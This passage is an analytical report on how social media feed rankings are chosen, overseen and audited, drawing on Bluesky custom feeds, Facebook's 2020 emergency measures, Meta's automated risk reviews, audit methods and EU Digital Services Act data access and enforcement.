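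To order the remaining posts, Bonsai ranks them separately by relevance, recency and popularity. Each post earns points for its place in each ranking, and the user decides how much each ranking counts. Popularity is the number of likes, plus three times the reposts and twice the replies. The "Trending" setting therefore gives engagement more influence, although the formula counts everyone's reactions instead of predicting the user's own.

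Fifteen Bluesky users, all but one of them academics, tried Bonsai for a median of 11 days. They built 36 feeds, 15 of which included instructions to filter out or reduce some kind of content. When other people checked a sample of posts against the instructions, they judged 70% relevant and 16% irrelevant. Another 7% were posts the instructions should have excluded.

Participants liked being able to react to posts without worrying about the effect on their feeds. One said that a like, a reply or a repost meant something different from "I want to see this more". Some also felt less pressure about whom to follow. Academics often follow colleagues out of courtesy, and a chronological feed then shows them those colleagues' posts.

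The main drawback was the effort involved. Four people worked on their feeds and thought the improvement was worth it, while five made small edits and stopped once the result was good enough. The other six were disappointed with their first feeds and either gave up on them or built new ones. About a quarter of these enthusiastic volunteers were willing to keep tuning a feed, and the share among ordinary users is probably much smaller.

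Some preferences, such as a personal sense of humour, were hard to put into words. Bonsai also accepted requests that it couldn't fulfil. One person asked for more users from their area, and the system tried to follow the request although it had no location data. A platform that accepts written instructions should tell users which ones it can't follow, or they will think the feed is bad when a request fails.

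### Does choosing narrow what people see?

People who design their own feeds may filter out views they disagree with. One Bonsai user asked for trustworthy, neutral sources but added that "a bit of liberal bias is ok" and ruled out conservative outlets. Another admitted to already living in an echo chamber but disliked writing the rules for one. The simulation by Milli and colleagues supports this concern, because a feed built from stated preferences contained fewer posts by political opponents.

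An alternative feed should be compared with what people see now, though, and that is often narrow too. Gauthier and colleagues found that conservative posts made up only 9.3% of the political content in Democrats' ranked feeds on X, and even less, 5.4%, in their chronological feeds, presumably because people mostly follow their own side. For Republicans and independents, the conservative share was also slightly lower in the chronological feed, at 52.4% against 54.2%. Switching to a chronological feed can therefore narrow one group's view and slightly widen another's.

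Several Bonsai users reported more variety, including articles from newspapers they didn't usually follow. But nobody measured how varied the feeds were, and people with unusual academic interests may not represent the public. Designers can let users filter out insults separately from opinions, to reduce the risk that someone who wants a calmer feed will also exclude opposing views.

### Feeds that other people run

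On most platforms, outsiders who want to rank posts have to rely on browser extensions, which don't work in phone apps. Bluesky lets anyone run a feed for other users, who can place these custom feeds beside the platform's own and swipe between them. When someone opens a custom feed, Bluesky sends that person's identifier to the operator's server, which returns an ordered list of posts. Bluesky sets no conditions on what the list contains, so operators can make their feeds as partisan or as focused on engagement as they like.

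In *Paper Skygest*, Greenwood and Garg (2026) describe a feed they run at Cornell Tech. It picks out posts about academic papers from the accounts a user follows and shows the newest first. Some operators design feeds to correct a particular fault in other rankings. "Quiet Posters", for instance, prioritizes people who seldom post, which corrects the main bias of a chronological feed.

Between March and September 2025, an average of 1,029 people a day used Paper Skygest, and about 810 a week opened it on at least five days. About half of those who got past its introductory notices hardly came back after the first week, but the rest used it almost as often four months later. That is good retention for a service that spread by word of mouth, but the audience is small compared with the more than 300,000 academics whom an earlier study identified on Bluesky.

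Other custom feeds are larger. Greenwood and Garg report that Graze, a tool for building feeds without writing code, hosts thousands of custom feeds, many with tens of thousands of users. Bluesky had about 40 million users in October 2025, of whom just over a million were active each day. Even a popular feed therefore reaches a small part of the network, although users can switch to it with a swipe.

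### Who pays for them

Operators pay to run their own feeds, and using a language model to judge posts raises the cost. A Bonsai feed with 20 sources could require 2,000 judgements before the user sees anything, and the system checks for new posts every 30 minutes. El Malki and colleagues chose their model partly because their university had credits for it. Paper Skygest avoids the expense of a language model by looking for links to research sites and for certain keywords. Bonsai and Paper Skygest are both research projects, and Greenwood and Garg note that engineering and maintenance costs are among the reasons academics rarely keep such services running for long.

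According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, Graze runs a marketplace through which people who curate feeds can sell sponsored posts. The Institute argues that competition limits advertising, because users can drop a feed that carries too much of it without leaving Bluesky. That is an advantage over a platform that controls the only feed. But a feed operator who earns more when people scroll for longer has the same reason as a large platform to rank by engagement. Subscriptions would weaken that incentive, but would probably leave these feeds with an even smaller audience.

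### What the operators learn

The operator of a custom feed on Bluesky can learn who opens it and when. Likes and reposts are public, so the operator can match them to those visits. Greenwood and Garg did this to study how a post's position in the feed affects engagement, counting likes and reposts made within 30 seconds of a visit. They found that people were four times as likely to like a post in first place as one that never rose above fifth.

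This is fairly harmless for a feed about academic papers, but the operator of a feed about depression or abortion would hold a list of people interested in the subject and the times of their visits. Greenwood and Garg show a notice about data collection on each user's first five visits, and users can opt out and keep the feed. They added the notice several months after the feed launched, and the way Bluesky delivers feeds doesn't require less careful operators to show one.

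Written instructions can reveal more about a user than likes do. One Bonsai participant wanted to see less about a political conflict because it was harming their mental health, but hesitated to write this down. Extensions such as Alexandria also send other people's posts to the developers' server and to a language model without those people's consent.

Operators can avoid some of this by collecting less data. Paper Skygest prepares each user's list in advance, so its server needs a user's identifier only to find the right list. A feed that works this way doesn't need to keep a record of visits unless the operator wants to study its users or sell advertising to them.

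## Human oversight inside the platform

Most people stay with a platform's default ranking, so the staff who set its weights have more influence over what users see than any settings page. But these staff can't check each result individually. In Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* (2026), which covers the Facebook feed in the United States from April to June 2026, the 20 posts that reached the most people accounted for only about 0.03% of all views, even though the top post reached 38.9 million accounts. Staff who read the top 2,000 posts would therefore cover at most 3% of views. Reading a post also wouldn't show them whether it was ranked well for each person who saw it, because a post that suits one person's feed may be unwelcome in another's.

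People can oversee decisions that apply to every feed, such as the objective, the weights and whether to launch a change. They can also step in during an emergency and check samples of what users see. If reviewers judge 5% of 1,000 randomly chosen views harmful, the true share is probably between 3.6% and 6.4%, whether the platform has a million views or a trillion. However, a fault that affects one view in 10,000 would probably not appear in the sample. To find rare faults, reviewers need separate samples from where they expect those faults, such as teenagers' feeds or posts in a minority dialect.

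For countries outside the United States, Moehring and colleagues recommend that platforms continuously publish a representative sample of the public posts people see in a typical session. Outsiders could then repeat part of this check.

### A working arrangement

Suppose a team wants to cut the comment weight from 10 to 1, as in the earlier example. A platform could handle the change in six steps:

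1. Name an owner. One person is responsible for the comment weight, including any later change to it by another team.
2. Write down the reason. The owner states what the change should improve, by how much, and what result would show that it had failed.
3. Send it to independent reviewers. Bonuses and promotions at many platforms depend on engagement, so the reviewers need a different manager and different targets from the team proposing the change. They also need the power to refuse it.
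4. Set limits that stop the launch. If a test result breaches one of them, the software blocks the release until the reviewers approve an exception in writing.
5. Record the decision in a log that auditors can read.
6. Let creators appeal against penalties on their posts or accounts.

An entry in the log might look like this (the details are invented):

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Weight and scope | Predicted comments, all posts, all countries |
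| Change | From 10 to 1 |
| Owner | Head of feed ranking |
| Reason | Comments reward quarrels, so survey scores should rise without them |
| Test result | Survey scores up 0.04 SD, daily users down 0.3% (95% interval −0.7% to +0.1%) |
| Decision | Approved, with one reviewer against |
| Next review | In six months |

The log should include refusals and reversals, and nobody should be able to edit old entries. Bagchi and colleagues point out that platforms don't register even major ranking changes. A company that knew researchers were studying its feed could therefore improve the feed until the study ended. A dated record would make such a temporary change much harder to hide.

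The reviewers also need a rule for choosing which changes to review. If the product team decides, it can describe a large change as routine tuning. A better rule is to require a review when rescoring old feeds with the new weight changes more than a set share of the top places. That share should be measured against the ranking at the last full review, so that a series of small changes can't avoid another one.

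Creators can appeal a label or penalty that follows a post or account everywhere, but they can't sensibly appeal each placement in a feed. A post's position differs from feed to feed, and most posts rank low simply because others score higher. The platform has to tell the creator about the penalty, and someone who had no part in imposing it should hear the appeal.

The speed of an appeal also matters, because reshared posts spread most during their first 24 hours, according to *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2024). Winning an appeal after a week does little for the post, though it can still lift a penalty on the account and alert engineers to a faulty classifier. Meta says people will continue to decide critical cases such as appeals against disabled accounts, according to the Romanian news report *Cine va decide ce este permis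 pe Facebook și Instagram* (Mediafax). An author can easily miss a demotion, so a right to appeal is of little use unless the platform notifies them.

### Facebook's emergency measures in 2020

The case for written reasons and a log rests largely on events at Facebook around the 2020 American election. Facebook assigned news publishers a secret quality score, called "news ecosystem quality", which normally played a minor part in ranking. Several days after the vote, Zuckerberg agreed to increase its weight, according to a New York Times report quoted by Gizmodo Australia.

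According to a later New York Times report, republished by Deccan Herald as *Facebook reverses postelection algorithm changes that boosted news from authoritative sources*, traffic from Facebook to CNN, NPR and the New York Times rose as a result, while traffic to partisan sites such as Breitbart and Occupy Democrats fell. Some employees asked at a company meeting whether the "nicer news feed" could stay. They were told the change was never meant to be permanent, and Facebook withdrew it in December.

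The boost was among the 63 "break-glass" measures that complicated the chronological-feed experiment described earlier. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) says that a leaked congressional memo, which Jackson helped write, describes 12 of them. The full list went to the House committee that investigated the 6 January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, but the public has never seen it.

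| Measure | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Demoting probable hate speech and incitement | Withdrawn in early December, restored after 6 January |
| Demoting posts with keywords about voter fraud | Withdrawn on 30 November, restored after 6 January, ended in late January |
| Demoting users who repeatedly posted false content | Withdrawn in December, restored temporarily in January |
| Demoting videos from publishers with low quality scores | Still in force when Meta gave the committee its list |
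| Not recommending groups less than 21 days old | Never withdrawn, as far as the public knows |

For hate speech and incitement, Facebook used "proportional demotion", which avoids a sharp threshold. If a classifier was 30% confident that a post broke the rules, the post lost 30% of its distribution. Internal messages suggest that this worked very well, but only if Facebook also acted on low-confidence predictions, since these covered most of the offending posts. Executives hesitated at first but gradually agreed. The drawback is that, if the confidence figures were accurate, seven in ten of the posts scored at 30% broke no rules but still lost distribution.

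### Did the emergency measures work?

González-Bailón and colleagues, whose team included Meta employees, tracked about a billion posts that Americans reshared between July 2020 and February 2021. They focused on posts with at least 100 reshares that fact-checkers had rated false. Views of these posts fell from about 50 million a day in July to almost none just before the election. Views jumped the day after the vote, fell again in November, and rose once Facebook began withdrawing the measures. The number of such posts increased about tenfold in the first half of December.

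The timing suggests that Facebook's interventions worked, but the study had no control group. Views had also been falling since July, well before the emergency period, which the researchers date from early October. They think Facebook was already tightening its moderation and that the emergency measures sped this up. Some of the measures removed posts instead of demoting them, so any effect can't be attributed to ranking alone.

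David Lazer, a co-author, told Northeastern Global News that Facebook had "pulled many switches" and that "we can't really say which one of them mattered". The academics on the team asked Meta for more details of the measures but didn't get them. Even a log of dates would have let them check whether views fell after each change.

The evidence on the news-quality boost is mixed. González-Bailón and colleagues cite an earlier study that suggested it had minimal effects. But Bagchi and colleagues note that this study looked at views of five prominent outlets, while their own data covered more than a thousand. In the larger set, the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell. Both results could be right if the boost mainly reduced views of less reliable outlets.

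Seeing less misinformation may not change what people believe. *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026) reports an experiment that cut exposure to repeat publishers of misinformation by about 70% for several months. The reduction had no measurable effect on a long list of outcomes, even among people who had previously seen a lot of this content. But the comparison group was using Facebook during the same election, so the emergency measures probably reduced its exposure too. A researcher writing in University of Technology Sydney's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) warns that large platforms may use the study to exonerate themselves. Average attitudes are also a poor test of measures against incitement, because it takes only a small number of people to riot.

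Accounts of why Facebook withdrew the measures differ. In *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day*, Guy Rosen (2021), then Facebook's vice-president for integrity, gives the company's version. He says that Facebook turned some measures off gradually as warning signs, such as spikes in reported posts, returned to earlier levels, and kept many others until the inauguration. He calls it absurd to blame the Capitol attack on how Facebook handled the measures.

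Some employees say the company put growth first, according to a book that Bagchi and colleagues cite. Jackson adds that Facebook ended some restrictions on groups after an internal study found that they reduced harm but greatly slowed group growth. Each explanation may apply to different measures. If Facebook had announced at the start of each measure what would lead it to end that measure, outsiders could have checked which explanation applied.

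### Fewer human reviewers since 2025

Meta used to require something close to the third step above. Teams of reviewers had to assess the risks of new features and updates and approve them before they could launch to billions of users. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) cites internal documents showing that the company planned to automate up to 90% of these reviews, including those of important changes to its algorithms. The product team fills in a questionnaire, and in most cases an AI system immediately lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team then confirms that it has met the requirements. Humans still review some projects, such as those with new risks, but human review is no longer the default.

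Meta told Allyn and Bond that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still handle "novel and complex issues", and that it was auditing the automated decisions. But the documents showed that it was considering automation for youth risk, AI safety and integrity, a category that includes violent content and falsehoods. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". The questionnaire is weak because it relies on the team to foresee risks. If a team doesn't foresee that a higher comment weight will reward insults, it won't mention insults in its answers, and the automated reviewer is unlikely to check for them.

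Meta then needed fewer people for the work, and in October 2025 it cut jobs in its risk organisation (Shibu, 2025, *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*). Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* puts the number at more than 100. Meta has also switched off the ranking system that limited the spread of misinformation in the United States, according to Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading*. The system's signals included whether a page had shared a lot of false news before and whether commenters said they didn't believe a post.

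Moderators, who decide whether posts break the rules, have also lost work to automation. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* cites a Financial Times report that language models have taken over roughly half of Meta's human moderation requests. Meta says its models make 13% fewer errors than people and catch 10% more violations. One insider says the models still remove or hide harmless posts and the change has too little oversight.

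Lo's *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* reports that TikTok cut trust and safety jobs in 2026, as it had the year before. In August it announced that it would close its Nashville office, where some of its moderators worked, cutting 250 jobs. Outlook Business' *TikTok Cuts 250 Jobs, Closes Nashville Office Amid Global Restructuring* (2026) reports that another 667 roles were at risk in Dublin, though TikTok promised hundreds of new specialist safety posts there.

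Moderators don't set ranking weights, so these cuts are not direct evidence of weaker oversight of ranking. The cuts still matter for that oversight because Meta trains its models on past decisions by human reviewers, and a platform needs new human judgements to notice when a classifier goes wrong. These figures don't show whether feeds have got worse. Europe may eventually offer a comparison, since Meta said in an internal announcement that its Irish headquarters would keep control of decisions about products and data in the European Union. If the European review system and the one used elsewhere both assess the same ranking change, auditors could compare the risks each finds.

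### Who should choose the objective?

A review body can check whether a change serves the platform's objective, but someone has to choose the objective first.

The company has the best practical claim to oversee its ranking algorithm because it knows the system, can test a change before launching it, and loses money if users leave. It can also act within days, as Facebook did in November 2020. But it can reverse itself just as quickly, for reasons it need not disclose. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) describes another decision of this kind. Neither readers nor publishers had a vote on how much news Facebook should show.

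Editors have experience of judging what is important as well as what is popular, and readers know whom to hold responsible. A public broadcaster or newspaper can use editors far more directly than Facebook could. If a news site publishes 200 stories a day and an editor spends two minutes scoring each for importance, the work takes less than seven hours, and the site can add the scores to its ranking formula as another term. Editors should have a limited number of top scores, or every desk will rate its own stories as essential. On a platform with trillions of eligible posts, editors can only rate sources or samples. Editors may also share a professional outlook that much of the audience does not.

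Users have the strongest claim over their own feeds, and it is hard to justify overruling someone who wants fewer arguments or more football. Their claim is weaker when a feed affects other people.

A representative public panel could decide questions that individual settings can't. The organisers would choose members by lot, pay them for their time, let them question experts who disagree, and then ask them to decide. The question should be concrete, such as whether the small fall in polarisation that Stray and colleagues found would be worth a small drop in use. More testing won't answer that question because it depends on values.

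The panel's authority depends on its mandate. If the company writes the question, picks the experts and can ignore the answer, the exercise is closer to market research. The company should promise in advance either to adopt the recommendation or to publish its reasons for refusing. A panel also gives only a rough measure of public opinion. If 60 of 100 members support a change, public support could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 70%. A panel's advantage over a poll is that its members have heard the evidence and had to answer each other's objections.

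Only the state can bind every platform at once. A company that accepts less use in return for less hostility may lose advertising to rivals that don't, and a common rule removes that disadvantage. An elected government also has a mandate to protect people who don't use the platform. But a government that chose the ranking objective could favour its own supporters, and its successor would inherit that power. The state therefore has good reason to require testing and disclosure but leave judgements about political content to others.

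The company is the natural choice to control the weights because it can measure their effects. But it has a much weaker claim to decide alone how much hostility the public should accept in exchange for its growth, and a panel is better suited to that question.

### Paternalism and political manipulation

Critics say it is paternalistic to rank by anything other than engagement, because the platform then presumes to know better than its users what they should read. Defenders usually reply that ranking by engagement is also a choice. Facebook employees decided that an angry reaction was worth five likes, and users had no say. Ranking by engagement can also have political effects, as Gauthier and colleagues found on X.

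This reply shows that no ranking is neutral, but some objectives still respect users more than others. A ranking based on what people say they want is less paternalistic than one based on what experts think they need, and both are easier to defend if people can switch them off. The charge of paternalism also depends on who gets hurt. It doesn't apply when a platform demotes a false rumour to protect the people the rumour is about, because the platform isn't protecting readers from their own choices. A better objection in that case is that the platform might be wrong about the rumour.

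The charge of political manipulation is harder to answer. Facebook's news-quality boost, for example, used a secret score to change which publishers people saw while officials were still counting votes, and the company's chief executive approved it. Sites on both the left and the right lost traffic, which counts against the charge that Facebook was helping one side. But outsiders couldn't inspect the score, and a less scrupulous owner could use the same method to help a candidate.

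Declining to act can also be political. According to Deccan Herald, employees told the New York Times that executives had scaled back or vetoed other measures, sometimes because the measures reduced usage and sometimes because the executives feared they would disproportionately harm right-wing publishers. A fair rule can affect the two sides unequally. Suppose each side publishes 1,000 posts, of which 100 are false on one side and 200 on the other. A classifier that catches 90% of false posts and wrongly flags 2% of accurate ones on both sides will demote 108 posts from the first side and 196 from the second.

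A platform accused of bias should publish its error rates for each side, not just the number of demotions. Critics will reasonably ask who decided which posts were false, so raters from both sides could check a sample. The platform should also write down its demotion rule and test it before an election campaign begins, because it is harder at that point to predict which side will benefit.

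## Auditing a ranking from outside

When a platform publishes its own error rates, someone it doesn't control still has to check them. An outside auditor can investigate what a ranking shows people, what it causes, or whether the company does what it says. Suppose a platform announces that it has cut the weight on comments. An auditor could measure whether hostile posts now fill less of people's feeds, test whether the cut caused any change, or check whether the company made the cut. A method that works for one of these questions may not help much with another.

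| Method | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Automated test accounts | How the feed responds when one thing about an account changes | What real people see |
| Data donated by users | What the donors saw | What another ranking would have shown them |
| Comparison with a baseline feed | How the ranking's choices differ from the baseline | How the difference affects people |
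| Published code | Which mechanisms exist | Which ones run, and how strongly |
| Internal data and experiments | What a change causes among real users | Results that outsiders can recalculate, unless they get the data |

### Test accounts and donated histories

A sock puppet is an automated test account that uses a platform as a person would. Auditors control everything it does, so they can set up two groups of identical accounts and have only one group watch political videos. If the groups' feeds then differ more than the feeds of identical accounts normally do, the videos are the likely cause.

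Fake accounts used in audits are hard to make convincing. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) used 25 accounts posing as people aged 22 to 25. In a pilot, accounts passively watched many left-leaning or right-leaning election videos, but this wasn't enough to make TikTok tailor their feeds politically. The researchers changed the training, then checked about 60 recommended videos per account to see whether TikTok had picked up the intended leaning. They collected these videos without playing them, because playing one could alter later recommendations. Without this check, they could have mistaken badly trained accounts for evidence that TikTok ignores people's politics.

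Test accounts are well suited to checking a company's claims. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) tested whether TikTok's feed controls work by cloning accounts, so that copies with the same history could try different controls. The researchers caution that a control can have a detectable effect and still do less than users expect. In *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising and the profiling of minors on TikTok, an account posing as a 17-year-old interested in fitness received a video with a paid partnership. One such video shows that this content can reach a minor, but an auditor would need to compare many accounts with different ages and interests to show that TikTok targets minors with it.

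Audit findings can go out of date quickly. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) cites a re-examination of earlier TikTok audits that reported their results were hard to reproduce and valid only for a short time.

Real users can supply the ordinary behaviour that test accounts lack. For *SILC* (2026), a study of video delivery, 100 TikTok users shared their viewing histories for $15 each. The median history contained 46,600 different videos, with the time and length of each viewing. An auditor could use such records to measure how often hostile videos reached these users. But the users were volunteers, two-thirds of them women, and their histories don't list the videos TikTok could have shown them instead. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) acknowledges a similar limit, as it describes what Twitter users experienced but doesn't claim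 to separate the algorithm's effect from the users' preferences.

Donated data can also help test what a company does with personal information. European data protection law gives people the right to a copy of their data, and *Does Ad-Free Mean Less Data Collection?* (2026) used such copies to compare data collection under different subscriptions. But the company prepares these copies, so the auditor needs a way to check that they are complete.

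### Measuring amplification

Amplification is how much more often one ranking shows a kind of content than a baseline ranking does. The cleanest way to measure it is to collect both feeds for the same person at the same moment, as Milli and colleagues did on Twitter.

Suppose 20 of 100 posts in the baseline feed are hostile, and 30 of 100 in the ranked feed. The amplification is 30% ÷ 20%, or 1.5. To see whether chance could explain the difference, the auditor divides it by its standard error:

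**z = (0.30 − 0.20) ÷ √(0.25 × 0.75 × 2/n)**

Here n is the number of posts in each feed, and 0.25 is the hostile share of the two feeds combined. A z above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

| Posts in each feed | z | 95% interval for the amplification |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.6 | 0.9 to 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 5.2 | 1.3 to 1.8 |

With 100 posts in each feed, chance could explain the difference in hostility, and the ranking might not amplify hostility at all. Chance is a very unlikely explanation if each feed has 1,000 posts, provided the posts are independent.

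The posts wouldn't be independent if only 20 people supplied the 1,000 posts from each feed, because one person may see mostly quarrels and another mostly gardening. Suppose the two feeds come from different people, each person supplies 50 posts, and posts seen by the same person have a correlation of 0.2. Then 1,000 posts carry as much information as about 93 independent ones (1,000 ÷ (1 + 49 × 0.2)), and z falls back to 1.6. If the same 20 people supply both feeds, the auditor should calculate the difference between the feeds for each person and test whether the average difference is greater than zero.

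A few popular posts can distort an average too. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) cites an analysis of TikTok videos about Israel and Gaza in which the pro-Palestinian side had nearly five times the mean views but a slightly lower median, because a small number of hits raised the mean. The same paper describes Twitter's own study of seven countries, which found that the ranking amplified right-leaning content in six of them but found no significant link between an individual politician's party and amplification. An auditor should therefore decide in advance whether the claim is about posts, accounts or parties.

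### Amplified compared with what?

The same ranked feed, with 30% hostile posts, can produce very different results depending on the baseline. The shares below are invented.

| Baseline | Hostile share | Amplification |
|---|---|---|
| All public posts on the platform | 10% | 3.0 |
| The same number of posts from each followed account | 15% | 2.0 |
| Newest posts from followed accounts | 20% | 1.5 |
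| The shortlist before scoring | 30% | 1.0 |
| Last year's ranking | 40% | 0.75 |

A critic could report that the platform triples people's exposure to hostility while the company reports that it has cut exposure by a quarter, and both could be telling the truth. The shortlist baseline helps locate the problem. An amplification of 1.0 against this baseline means scoring added no hostility, so an auditor should examine how the platform finds candidates.

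A chronological baseline is suited to estimating what would happen if people switched feeds. But it favours frequent posters, and the ranking can alter it by changing whom people follow. If newly followed accounts raised the hostile share of the chronological feed from 15% to 20%, amplification would fall from 2.0 to 1.5 even if the ranked feed stayed the same.

Comparing a feed with all public posts requires a fair sample of those posts. Researchers often have to get one through a platform's research interface, and *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) notes that the data these interfaces return differ from what ordinary users can see. The platform decides which formats and account types to include. If it left out a format in which hostile posts were common, the sample would be less hostile than public posts as a whole, and the ranking would seem to amplify hostility more than it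 does. An auditor should report results for at least two baselines and explain what each one compares.

### What X's code has revealed

Published code can show how a platform says it ranks posts, but auditors have rarely had access to it. Bekavac and Mayer cite a review of 176 algorithm audits. Only one of those audits inspected source code directly, and it did not examine a recommender system. X is the main exception among large social networks, and the contents of its code releases have varied.

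| Release | What X published | Important omissions |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Much of the code, and a set of weights | Trained models and their data |
| September 2025 | Code showing where Grok's labels enter the ranking | Working weights, trained models, Grok's instructions |
| January 2026 | A rewritten ranking system | Weights, trained model, training data |
| May 2026 | A version that outsiders can run, with a small trained model | Values of the weights |
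| August 2026 | The working weights | Grok systems that predict rule-breaking |

Even the published weights have caused confusion. Bekavac and Mayer put the 2023 reply weight at 27 likes, half the value of the 27 retweets mentioned earlier. According to Engadget, X said it left the weights out in January 2026 "for security reasons".

Bekavac and Mayer audited X's September 2025 code, which runs to about 615,000 lines. They started from the finished feed, traced each decision back towards its source, and found 13 gaps where the next step was not in the published files. Some rules were completely visible, such as the 48-hour age limit, but most filtering and ranking decisions depended on models, labels or settings that X had not released.

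Their method also guarded against false findings. The release still contained old code that the 2025 feed never reached, with 36 references to settings that X no longer defined. Some of these concerned filters against posts from "competitor" accounts. Someone who only searched the files could have wrongly accused X of using those filters in the feed.

One live component labelled posts as politically left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, this label does not affect recommendations, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release to contradict that. The software could also record how many posts of each kind it served to each viewer. This recording was off by default, and one can't tell from the code whether X turned it on or what X did with any records.

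X described its May 2026 model as a "mini" version, so running it shows how the stages fit together but not how the live model would score a post. The newsletter Machine Learning At Scale found that engineers still set weights for 22 actions in that version, contrary to its earlier assumption that the Grok-based system had replaced those weights.

An auditor who sees only the weights can't detect a bias in the predictions they multiply. In Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, media researcher Gregor Wiedemann argues that X no longer needs to write political preferences into its code, because a model trained on engagement can learn to favour populist content. He doesn't test the model, but he explains why a ranking could have political preferences even if its code contains none.

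Outsiders also can't confirm that X runs the code it published, but they can test parts of it. For example, if the code discards posts older than 48 hours but test accounts keep receiving week-old posts in the ranked feed, the published code is incomplete or out of date. To confirm the weights, however, an auditor would need the live model's predictions for a set of posts and the order in which X showed them.

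### Access to internal data

Researchers who work with a platform can measure the effects of its ranking much more directly. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a randomised experiment on a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users. The experiment temporarily altered the recommendation system itself, so the researchers could study how its recommendations changed after the intervention ended, which is harder to do with a browser extension.

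Readers of an internal audit have to trust the people with access to the data. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), an internal audit of a news app, reports only totals and averages, and only authorised staff could use the logs. The researchers explain that a timed record of what someone reads could identify that person even without a name. This is a good reason not to publish the logs, but without them outsiders can't check the calculations.

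Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) is meant to let independent researchers study very large platforms without depending on the companies' goodwill. Since 2023, Article 40(12) has required these platforms to give eligible researchers access to public data, such as posts and their likes. Article 40(4) covers internal data. According to Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS : l'Europe force l'ouverture des données, leur exploitation reste verrouillée*, a Commission official said these data include individuals' exposure to content and the results of tests on algorithms. An auditor would need those records to check whether cutting the comment weight had the effect the company claimed.

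The rules for internal data came in a delegated act, a supplementary EU regulation, that the Commission adopted in July 2025. Applications opened that October and work as follows:

1. Researchers apply through an online portal, with a separate application for each platform.
2. The regulator in the platform's home country decides whether they qualify. They must belong to a research institution, have no commercial interest, protect the data, study risks covered by the DSA, and publish their results free of charge.
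3. If they qualify, the regulator sends the platform a formal request for the data.
4. The researchers use the data under security conditions that the regulator sets.

Most cases go to Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán, which is responsible for 15 of the 25 designated services, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran. In the Irish regulator's survey, 103 of 116 prospective applicants planned to apply within a year. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). They had approved none by mid-September, according to a talk by Katrin Weller of the research institute GESIS, reported in Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026).

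DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026) describes a team that applied to study TikTok on the day the portal opened and waited about 80 working days to be rejected on five of seven conditions, including proof of its independence and data security. Strict conditions are reasonable because internal data can expose people's private lives. But researchers also have to show that they need particular data without having seen what a company holds. Platforms must publish catalogues of their data to help with this, but Weller called the catalogues highly superficial. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) adds that researchers often need data to win funding and funding to get through the application.

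Researchers could use Bekavac and Mayer's gaps to write more precise requests. For instance, to find out whether X favours paying subscribers, a researcher could ask for the model's scores on matched posts with the author's subscription status switched on and off.

### Enforcement against X, Meta and TikTok

The Commission has so far enforced Article 40 only over public data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for three breaches of the DSA, including restricting researchers' access (Fabbri, 2026, *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*). X had approved just under 5% of researchers' requests, according to the netzpolitik.org article *Digital Services Act*. It offered researchers only what anyone could buy for $5,000 a month (Marsh and Seiling, 2026, *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*).

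Other platforms can expect the Commission to hold them to the standards set in the decision. Taking more than two months to handle a request counts as undue delay, and eligible researchers can collect public posts automatically without asking first. Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* reports that platforms also can't reject researchers because of their affiliation or location. X had until mid-April 2026 to submit a compliance plan. These standards make it easier to collect posts for a baseline, but public posts don't show who saw them.

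In October 2025 the European Commission also preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had failed to give researchers adequate access to public data (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). Castanet's *EU accuses Meta and TikTok of breaching transparency rules* reports that Meta said its tools met the law's requirements, while TikTok said the DSA conflicted with EU privacy law. Meta has since made binding commitments on reports of illegal content and users' complaints, but not on researchers' access, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*.

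### Yearly audits under Article 37

Article 37 of the DSA requires the largest platforms to have an independent audit every year and to act on the recommendations if the result isn't positive. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) explains that the auditors check compliance with a wide range of duties, including assessing and reducing risks from the platform's algorithms. If they find a fault, the platform must publish a report on how it responded.

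Platforms choose and pay the auditors. Article 37 forbids fees that depend on the result, but an auditor may still hope to keep the client. Even so, auditors sometimes find against the platforms that pay them. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that FTI Consulting found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. FTI also found that AliExpress had not shown that its measures against illegal and unsafe products were effective enough. Neither finding concerned the ranking of a social media feed.

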